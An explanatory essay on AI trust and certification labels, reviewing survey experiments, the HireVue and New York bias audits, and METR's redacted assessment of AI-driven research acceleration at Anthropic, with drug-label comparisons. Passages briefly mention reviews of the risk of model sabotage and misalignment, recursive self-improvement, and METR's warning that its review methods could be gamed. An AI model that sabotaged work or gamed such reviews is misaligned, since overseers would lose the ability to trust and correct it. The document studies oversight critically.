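Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others who matched the Swiss population by age and gender. They used a real label, the Digital Trust Label of the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation that also gave 2,500 Swiss francs towards the research. A company earns the label by passing an outside audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". The foundation designed it for digital services in general, not for AI.

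Each person in the survey picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. The researchers then introduced the label and asked them to give the same ratings again, imagining that the AI had earned the label.

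| Average rating out of 100 | Without label | With label | Rise | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 | 0.51 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 | 0.47 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 | 0.49 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | 4.6 | 0.27 |

The effect size is the rise divided by the standard deviation of people's changes, and values around 0.5 count as medium.

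Scharowski and colleagues conclude that labels have more effect when the stakes are high. The rises in points support this, but people already trusted the low-stakes uses, which left less room for improvement. For trust, the label closed about 18% of the gap to 100 at high stakes and 20% at low stakes. The apparent difference may therefore come from the scale. (People did want labels more for high-stakes uses: 63% preferred one there, against 22% for the low-stakes use.)

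A bigger problem is that everyone rated the unlabelled AI first. Between the two ratings, the survey asked whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, and 71% said yes. Some participants may then have raised their second ratings to be consistent with that answer. The survey had no comparison group that gave both ratings without seeing a label, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise this explains.

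### What people could not learn from the label

The interviewees liked the label mainly because it addressed their worries about personal data. But they noticed that it left out how often the AI was right. One wanted to know whether a system had been "99% correct" rather than 80%, and some warned that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust". The study did not measure whether this happens.

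The word "reliability" on the label could easily mislead someone who wants to know how well a product works. One of its criteria is that the company takes steps to keep the service running, which the maker of a hiring program could do even if the program ranked every candidate badly. Eight of the 12 interviewees said the label's definition of reliability matched what they had in mind. Eleven said the same of security but only two of "fair user interaction", so a label with published criteria can still give most readers the wrong idea about one of its four headings.

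### Labels that list principles

Showing the label to one group and not to another avoids the before-and-after problem. *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that did this. Their main example was MyJob, an imaginary program that decides which job applicants get an interview. People used seven-point scales to rate their trust in its competence ("MyJob is competent"), their trust in its goodwill and integrity ("MyJob cares about my well-being") and their intention to use such systems.

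| Study and label | People in the study | Competence | Goodwill and integrity | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, simple label | 128, mostly in Germany | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| Study 2, simple label | 232, mostly in Germany | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| Study 2, label listing principles | (same study) | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| Study 3, label listing principles | 846, representative of the UK | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

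The figures are differences from a group that saw no label. All are statistically significant, but they vary a lot. Studies 1 and 2 used the same program and the same simple label, and both recruited volunteers through social media, yet the effect on intention to use was twice as large in Study 2. Study 3 had by far the best sample and found much smaller effects than Study 2. Its comparison group was also told that their system "has not received a certification label", which should have made the effects larger. The most believable estimate is a rise of somewhat under one point out of seven.

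The longer label in Study 2 listed the European Commission expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, such as transparency and accountability. It raised trust in MyJob's competence by 0.55 points more than the simple label did, and trust in its goodwill and integrity by 0.41 points more. De Almeida and colleagues take this as a reason to put comprehensive information on labels.

That is good advice for a company that wants to be trusted, but people could learn from the list only which qualities an assessor had looked for, not how well MyJob did on any of them. Knowing the criteria is somewhat useful, so a small rise in trust could be reasonable. But a company with a barely adequate system could print the same seven principles as a company with an excellent one.

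The results for goodwill are odder. In Study 3, the label raised the average goodwill score from 3.75 to 4.69, from slightly below the scale's midpoint to above it. An audit could provide evidence of integrity, such as whether a company keeps its promises about data, but it could not show that a hiring program cares about an applicant's well-being. However, the statement about caring was only one of six on the scale, and the paper does not report its results separately.

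Study 3 also varied the stakes by showing half the participants a music recommender instead of MyJob. The label worked about equally well for both, which fits the idea that the difference in the Swiss survey came from the scale.

Everyone in Study 3 also rated a system that never had a label. People whose other system was labelled trusted its competence 0.30 points less than people who saw no labels, and were less inclined to use it. The paper does not make clear whether all of them saw the labelled system first. The effect is small, but it would hurt good products whose makers could not afford an audit or were still waiting for one.

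### Graded labels and missing labels

When a yes-or-no label is missing, people can't tell whether the product failed the audit or never had one. Graded labels, like the coloured scores on food packaging, can show bad results as well as good ones.

Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, asked 102 people to rate an imaginary smart fridge and voice assistant, first without a label and then with labels that gave a low, intermediate or high grade for data security and privacy. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, used a more realistic setting. 100 people in Germany and Austria saw 16 products with computer-generated pictures, invented brands and, in half the cases, an advertising slogan. Some products had no label, and the others had a red, yellow or green light showing how well they supposedly met the seven European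 requirements.

In both experiments, trust rose with the grade, and people said they would pay more for a product with a better grade. The 2026 data on trust were about 7 × 10^231 times more likely if the grade mattered than if it did not. This ratio shows how strong the evidence for an effect is, not how large the effect is, and the paper plots the average ratings but doesn't give their values. The slogans had no effect, with or without a label.

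In the 2025 experiment, people trusted products more when the label gave the grade in words than when it used a graphic, although they were willing to pay more for a better grade when they saw the graphic. The result for trust and the list of principles in Study 2 suggest that more text makes a label more persuasive, even if the text gives little information about the product.

More detailed labels also give people more to misunderstand. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues showed 16 people, mostly software developers and engineers, graded labels for two image-recognition models. The labels included accuracy, which the Swiss interviewees had wanted, but accuracy and "robustness" were among the figures that caused the most confusion. Robustness meant how well a model performs on deliberately altered inputs, but one interviewee thought it meant that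 the model "hallucinates very little". Another asked, "what does it mean for me when it is green?"

In both of Pfeuffer's experiments, people rated unlabelled products about the same as products with the middle grade, and so trusted them more than products with a red light. Pfeuffer calls this a bias, but it may be sensible, because if a third of all products deserve each grade, the middle grade is the best guess for a product you know nothing about.

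Treating an unlabelled product as if it were yellow stops being sensible once companies can choose whether to show their grade. Suppose 300 products are divided equally among red, yellow and green, worth 1, 2 and 3 points. A company with a red light gains by removing it, because people will then treat its product as yellow. A company with a yellow light loses nothing by removing it. If all the red and yellow lights are removed, the 200 unlabelled products are worth 1.5 points on average, but people still rate them at 2. This is a good argument for Pfeuffer's proposal to make graded labels compulsory. Sellers of website security seals created the same problem by making a seal invisible after a site failed a scan.

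Pfeuffer also found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI reacted more strongly to the grades, and suggested that people may need some knowledge to benefit from a label. But the experiment assigned the grades to the products at random, and reacting more strongly to a grade is only useful if the grade reflects something about the product.

### Who issues the label

Not every experiment found that labels increase trust. *In seal we trust?* (2024), by Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, reports that seals generally made no difference, although people who trusted the institution behind a seal also trusted the AI more. Participants most wanted AI systems to be verified, yet they understood verification seals least, which makes these seals easy to sell.

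People prefer labels issued by the government to labels issued by companies. When the Swiss survey asked who should award a label, 49% of the answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. In an online experiment that Blösser and Weihrauch report in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, consumers also approved most of the government, and more of non-profit bodies than of for-profit ones.

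The practitioners Fischer and colleagues interviewed were more divided. An independent central authority was the most popular idea, but nearly half worried about subjectivity, and one pointed out that an authority could be "bribed". Others preferred open tools that would let anyone repeat the assessment. One would rather test a model himself than rely on a label.

These preferences show whose label people would believe, not whose label would be accurate. Blösser and Weihrauch review academic proposals, some of which favor self-certification on the grounds that governments often lack the expertise and cannot keep up with AI. Non-profit status does not guarantee accuracy either. TRUSTe was still a non-profit in 2006, when Edelman found that websites with its seal were riskier than those without.

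### Raising trust and calibrating it

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well a system performs. A label improves calibration if it makes people rely more on good systems and less on bad ones. A label that makes people rely more on every system raises trust without improving calibration.

Suppose one AI system gives the right answer 90% of the time and another 60%. People ask each system 200 questions and can't tell which answers are right. Without labels, they accept 70% of each system's answers. The table compares this with two kinds of label. The first goes on both systems and raises acceptance to 85%. The second is graded and accurate, so people accept 85% of the better system's answers and 55% of the worse one's.

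| Label | Answers accepted, of 400 | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | 210 | 70 | 75% |
| Same label on both systems | 340 | 255 | 85 | 75% |
| Accurate grades | 280 | 219 | 61 | 78% |

Only the second label, which grades each system accurately, helps people choose better. The first label, which is the same on both systems, leads people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones in exactly the same proportion as before. In an experiment that measured only average trust, the first label would look like a success and the second like a failure, because the accurate grades leave the total number of accepted answers unchanged.

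The Swiss survey, the three studies by de Almeida and colleagues and both of Pfeuffer's experiments cannot show whether a rise in trust after seeing a label was justified, because MyJob has no error rate and an invented fridge is neither safe nor unsafe. The experiment with seals on 493 online shops similarly could not show whether the extra purchases were a mistake. Pfeuffer chose imaginary products to separate the effect of the label from the qualities of the product. That is a good way to find out whether people notice a label, but Pfeuffer's conclusion that labels help people calibrate their trust goes further than the data, because the participants followed the grades and would have followed wrong grades just as readily.

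Participants also had to read an explanation of the label first. In Study 3, for example, they read that a panel of experts had checked the product against criteria from the European Commission's expert group. People who see a badge on a real website usually get no such explanation. They might respond less strongly because the badge is unfamiliar, or more strongly because they imagine a stricter check.

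### The missing experiment

To test whether labels cause overconfidence, researchers would have to use real systems with known error rates. They could take three chatbots that correctly answer, say, 60%, 75% and 90% of a set of tax questions. Each participant would see answers from one chatbot with no label, a "certified" badge alone, a badge with a sentence about what the assessor checked, or a badge with the measured accuracy. Participants could accept an answer, reject it, or spend some of their payment on looking it up, and would earn money for getting the question right.

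The most important results would be how many right and wrong answers people accepted under each label, and how often they paid to check. The researchers should also ask people to estimate the chatbot's accuracy. If people who see the bare badge guess 90% and the chatbot is right 75% of the time, they are overconfident by 15 percentage points. If people without the badge are overconfident by 5 points, the badge accounts for the other 10.

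The same approach would work for code marked "verified". Programmers could review short AI-written functions, some of them marked "verified" because they come with a proof of one stated property, such as that a sorting routine's output is in order. Some of the verified functions would have a bug that the proof doesn't rule out, such as dropping repeated values. Programmers who understand the label would spend less time checking the order but just as much time checking for lost values, while those who read "verified" as "correct" would spend less time on both. This version needs no false labels, because the proofs would be real.

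Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on code or answers marked "verified". The nearest evidence is a second-hand summary, by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, of a finding that people lose more trust in an unreliable system if it was certified, because the certificate had raised their expectations. If that is right, experience may correct some overconfidence, but only in people who notice the errors. A job applicant may never learn that a hiring program rejected them wrongly.

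The missing experiment would be feasible. Suppose programmers accept 40% of faulty functions without the "verified" mark, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45% with it. If each programmer reviews ten faulty functions, and the same person's decisions are moderately correlated (0.2), each group would need about 430 people. The total of about 860 would be close to the 846 in Study 3, although programmers are harder to recruit than members of the public.

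## Independent audit claims about AI systems: HireVue, New York's bias audits and METR

The experiments on AI labels used invented products, so there was no real audit to compare with the label. Outside auditors have examined real AI systems since at least 2020, and they qualify their findings by stating which product they examined, what the company let them see and how sure they are. The company or journalist announcing the result decides how many of those qualifications to repeat.

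### HireVue's audit of its ready-made tests

HireVue sells software that records job applicants' video interviews and scores their answers for employers. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the company, partly over its use of facial analysis. HireVue later hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. According to HireVue's January 2021 announcement, the auditors concluded that the company's assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias.

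ORCAA's report has a narrower title, *Description of Algorithmic Audit: Pre-built Assessments*. It covers ready-made tests for people early in their careers. The audit did not examine the tests HireVue built for individual employers to predict how well their recruits would perform.

The auditors asked people with a stake in the tests what worried them. They arranged the answers in an "ethical matrix", a table with a row for each group and a column for each concern, and worked through the concerns with HireVue, relying largely on interviews and the company's own documents. This method can reveal problems that a statistician wouldn't think to look for. But it differs from running the software on applicants' data and counting its mistakes for each group, which is probably what most people imagine when they read "algorithmic audit". Because HireVue chose what to advertise, the phrase "as advertised"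 is also weaker than it sounds.

Readers who wanted to check the announcement against the report had to request a download from HireVue and accept terms that restricted how they could use it. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the report and argued in a January 2021 Fast Company article, *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable*, that the audit did not show all of HireVue's assessments to be unbiased. The audit had left out facial analysis and the predictions of employees' performance, which had drawn the most criticism.

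HireVue maintained that it had volunteered for outside scrutiny and was open about the result. It also announced that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments, because its language analysis had improved so much that video added little. That is a fair reason to leave facial analysis out of the audit, although it doesn't help people whom the older tests had already scored. Engler's complaint about scope is still convincing, because HireVue could have made the scope clear just by adding "pre-built" and "early-career" to its announcement.

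### New York's bias audits have no pass mark

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool in advance.

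The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool puts forward 80 of 200 men (40%) and 45 of 150 women (30%). The impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75, and the ratio for men is 1. If a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

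Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method may be harming a group. Local Law 144 has no such threshold and, according to the city's guidance, doesn't require employers to take any particular action in response to the results. An employer whose tool gets 0.75, or even 0.30, can comply by publishing the figure and giving the required notices, though it could still be breaking other laws against discrimination. An employer that claims to have "passed a bias audit" is therefore claiming more than the law provides. It can truthfully say that an auditor calculated the ratios, and report what they were.

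In the example, a standard 95% confidence interval for the women's ratio runs from 0.56 to 1.01. That barely includes 1, so the gap could be due to chance, but employers don't have to publish an interval. The required audit also doesn't cover age or disability. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would be useless for finding good employees, but in a large enough sample its ratios would be close to 1, closer than those of many real tools.

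Few applicants ever see the ratios in a bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched for the required documents at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law by not posting an audit report. Some probably don't use such tools, and employers decide for themselves whether a tool "substantially" assists their decisions, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing report is a violation.

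That discretion also makes the published ratios hard to interpret. An employer that gets a bad ratio has a good reason to reconsider whether the law applies to its tool, so the published ratios may be better than those of tools in general use.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's bias audit law. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of them went to the wrong place. The two complaints are therefore weak evidence that applicants were content, because many people who tried to complain may never have reached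 the department.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models. In 2026 it investigated whether AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The question matters for safety because models that help build better models could improve faster than people can test them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

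METR had much more access than ORCAA had at HireVue, but that access was limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor got access to try Anthropic's unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, before METR had reached a conclusion. A company that gets a SOC 2 report also has a lot of control over its scope, but Anthropic changed the scope after the work had begun.

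METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. "Well-specified" tasks are ones with clear instructions and clear right answers. The main public evidence is an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny reports how much the estimate depends on the method:

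| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | Around 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 "not surprising" |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other developers do, so that including those developers distorts the comparison. "Twice" would be an exaggeration under the first explanation but not the second.

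METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. With the 1.4 figure, the same share gives about 1.3 times. METR's numbers therefore support the claim "Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast" better than the claim "AI has made Anthropic twice as fast".

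### Most of the best evidence is redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice about redactions. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

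A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team with the same files might therefore have reached a different figure. Brinsa attributes the "twice" judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which suggests that METR's own team did not fully agree.

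One of METR's conclusions is particularly hard for outsiders to weigh. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats the conclusion but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems.) Readers therefore can't see which obstacles METR considered or why it dismissed them.

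METR also disclosed its own conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR noted too that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. The conflicts remain, but few of the audit reports behind other labels include as much about the auditor's incentives.

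### What Anthropic had told the public in August

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported to investors that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

METR also read the private version, which was less definite. As Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

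The public sentence was defensible as a report of the central estimate, but it was a poor guide to what Anthropic believed. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is as true of 1.2 as of 1.97, and the sentence left out the company's doubt about whether the true figure was above two.

The line matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold near it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to its research, and if AI is plausibly the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

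In early November, around the time METR published, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones, and under the policy's wording an expectation is sufficient.

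Anthropic's public position changed from "not yet" to "met" between August and November. Some of the change may reflect real progress in that time, but the private report shows that some of it came from doubt that Anthropic already had in August and did not publish.

### What the press did with "around twice"

The Associated Press covered METR's assessment the day it came out. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) open by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year ago. The words "well specified tasks" appear further down. The opening also changes the baseline, which in METR's assessment was a period of about 18 months ending in October 2025.

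ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) carries the same AP story under a one-line summary that Anthropic is developing its systems "twice as quickly as last year, despite" calls for a slowdown by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The summary omits the AP's "around" and has "despite" where the AP had "amid". "Despite" suggests that Anthropic ignored Amodei's advice, but he made the call on 12 September 2026, when most of the year that METR measured was already over.

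Other writers kept more of the auditor's qualifications. Lorica's post takes about two minutes to read and includes the restriction to well-defined tasks, the range from 1.1 to 2.9, the 1.4 figure and the redactions, so such qualifications can evidently fit in a few sentences. Mowshowitz gives the range too, but labels 1.3 to 3 a "CI", or confidence interval. According to Bot Mutiny, these figures wouldn't have surprised METR, so the label makes an informal judgement look like a statistical result.

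Leaving out an estimate's range can do more damage when someone uses the estimate in further calculations. Cotra uses METR's result to estimate how much AI must be speeding up each researcher. In her simple model, progress comes from better software and more computing power, which keeps growing at its old rate. To double overall progress, software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so she assumes that their labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or roughly 6 to 9 times. She widens this to between 4 and 9 to allow for uncertainty, then raises it to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find.

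The same arithmetic gives very different answers at the ends of METR's range. If overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, software has to improve 1.45 to 1.6 times as fast and labour has to speed up 2.1 to 2.6 times. If overall progress is 3 times as fast, labour has to speed up 16 to 25 times. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, but a reader who takes "twice" as a measurement would not know that the required labour speedup could change by a factor of ten within a range that METR considered unsurprising.

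### How much of the qualification survived

| Case | The auditor's qualification | The short public claim | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue | Ready-made tests for early-career candidates, examined largely through interviews and documents | Assessments "work as advertised" | Which tests, and how the auditors examined them |
| Local Law 144 | A set of ratios with no pass mark | "Passed a bias audit" | The ratios |
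| METR, in the AP's opening sentence | Likely around twice, on well-specified tasks, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising and most of the best evidence redacted | "Around twice as quickly" | The type of task, the range and the redactions |

Of the three cases, METR's qualifications were best preserved when others restated the findings. The AP kept "around" in its first sentence and the type of task in the body of the story, and several commentators made the redactions their main subject. This is probably partly because METR published the assessment on its own website, with the notice about redactions above everything else, so any journalist could check a restatement against the original within minutes. By contrast, HireVue controlled both the announcement and access to the report, and in New York the employer publishes the summary, if it decides that the law applies.

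But this comparison makes METR's arrangement look a little better than it was. METR could protect only the qualifications it was free to write down. Even a reader who repeats all of them accurately can't check the conclusion, because METR's readers never had much of the information behind it. The information that HireVue's readers lost was in the report.

Press coverage of METR's access had a similar problem. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR staff were getting access like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) told French readers in its headline that the company would not be able to silence the six evaluators. The headline was right that Anthropic could not veto publication, but the company could still require redactions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) mentioned in its first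 sentence. That power mattered a great deal three weeks later.

A developer's right to redact a review can matter more than its right to block publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to block publication altogether, but it made no redactions. The reviewers called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal risk report. The November assessment went much deeper into commercially sensitive data, and far less of its evidence reached the public.

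### Is a partial audit better than none?

Anthropic defends the arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying it can't publish everything because some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it shows the information to evaluators and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would be no report without them.

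All three cases give this argument some support. Engler could criticise HireVue's announcement only because there was a report to compare it with. The Comptroller could count potential violations because the law required employers to publish something. Without METR, the public would still have only "not yet by a factor of 2" for August, and would not know that the private estimate was so close to the threshold.

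The opposing argument is that a weak audit can protect a company from a stronger one. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu use "audit-washing" to mean inadequate audits that give false assurance, by analogy with the "greenwashing" of environmental claims. Such an audit can be accurate in every sentence and still persuade a customer or legislator that somebody is already dealing with the problem.

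*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) disputes Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff. METR also shares a research centre and many friendships with employees of AI companies. By the standards that apply to accountants, its staff would probably have to withdraw. Gyges concludes that offering METR as a meaningful check "looks like an attempt to evade oversight".

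Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic dropped the check on computing power, and METR could only report it. A bank can't cancel part of an inspection that way. METR (2026) also disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the draft summary of METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 before METR approved the final version. That is a normal way to correct errors, but readers can't tell which sentences the company changed.

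The suspicion that METR would go easy on Anthropic has less support. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it thought that Anthropic's survey of how staff used AI provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic then gave METR more access. In November, after Gyges had written, METR publicly disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold and drew attention to the redactions.

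The assessment hasn't deflected scrutiny so far either. Mowshowitz used it to urge Congress to obtain the full evidence, and he endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. The assessment could still become a substitute for regulation if legislators decide that voluntary access is enough.

How well a partial audit works also depends on the company's good faith. For the first of these reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts of its own case that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low. METR warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. METR has since had deeper access, which makes gaming harder, but it has still worked from records that Anthropic supplied.

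Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, suggested that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. (Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator itself.) Repeatable tests would solve much of the problem with a redacted report. Even if the files stayed secret, a second team without ties to METR or Anthropic could examine them and publish its own figure. If that figure was also about two, readers could believe it without having to trust METR alone.

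## How to word and read a label on an AI system

Most experiments on AI labels used invented products, so they couldn't show which wording leads readers to true conclusions. Two American trials of drug labels came closer to showing this, because the researchers knew which conclusions were false.

### What people read into drug labels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new prescription drugs, but approval doesn't guarantee that a drug has a large benefit or that all its serious side effects are known yet (Medical Xpress, *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits*, 2011). Many people think it does. In a survey of 2,944 US adults published in 2011 by the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, 39% believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs (Henry, *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*,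 2011), and 25% believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects (The People's Pharmacy, *Understanding Medication Risks and Benefits*).

Schwartz and Woloshin also asked people to choose between two drugs with the same known benefits and harms, one approved by the FDA that year and the other eight years earlier. The older drug was the better choice, because rare side effects may come to light only after many people have taken a drug. Slides from the National Academies show that 66% chose the new drug when they saw no explanation, and 47% did when a two-sentence note warned them about this risk.

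The trial assigned the notes at random, and a 19-point gap is far too large to be chance in a trial of this size. But almost half of the people who saw the note still picked the drug with the shorter record. Notes with instructions on what to do worked no better than notes that only explained the uncertainty, according to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*.

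The FDA can also call a drug a "breakthrough" therapy on preliminary evidence that it may substantially improve on existing treatments. In *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015), Krishnamurti and co-authors gave people one of five descriptions of a cancer drug. All five contained the same facts, including that tumours shrank in about half the patients and that the effect lasted seven months, as The Rheumatologist reports. One gave only the facts, one added the word "promising" and one added "breakthrough". The other two used "breakthrough" but explained that approval depended, or might depend, on further trials.

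The facts do not show that the drug saves lives. Yet 31% of those who read "breakthrough" without the explanation believed this had been proven, compared with 10% to 16% of those who read the explanation, according to Consultant360's *FDA's 'breakthrough drug' terminology confuses the public*. The explanation therefore prevented about half to two thirds of these false beliefs.

Experts also misread such labels. *What Do Doctors Know About FDA Drug Approval Standards* (Deak, 2016) describes a survey of 692 American physicians that found major gaps in their understanding of FDA approval and the breakthrough designation.

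### How far the drug trials apply to AI

The trials give good reason to think that people will read too much into a short AI label, and that a sentence or two of explanation can correct some of them. But AI labels are harder to explain than FDA approval, because approval has a legal meaning that one note can explain for every drug, and "audited" has no such meaning. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for several related activities, and warns that it is very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what the assessors want. Each AI label therefore needs its own explanation, usually from the company that sells the product.

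An old audit of an AI product is less reassuring than a recent one because the product may change every few weeks. By contrast, a long record is reassuring for a drug, which stays the same while doctors learn more about it.

The people in both trials had agreed to take a survey, and they were not choosing a drug they would use. Someone installing an app has less reason to read the note, so it would probably have a smaller effect on a real product page.

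### "Reasonable" and "limited" assurance

Auditors in other fields have standard wording for how sure they are. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for audits of anything other than past financial information, an auditor gives either reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance leads to a positive conclusion and limited assurance to a negative one, as Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, explains. For a hiring program, the two might read:

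- Reasonable: "In our opinion, the program's selection rates for men and women differed by less than 5 percentage points."
- Limited: "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the selection rates differed by 5 percentage points or more."

The limited version is easy to misread. The standard requires an auditor to do real work before writing it, but the same sentence would be true if the auditor had looked for only ten minutes.

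Nobody appears to have tested whether readers of AI audit reports notice the difference between the two levels. ACCA's survey is discouraging, since most respondents couldn't identify even a financial auditor's basic role, and this difference is much subtler.

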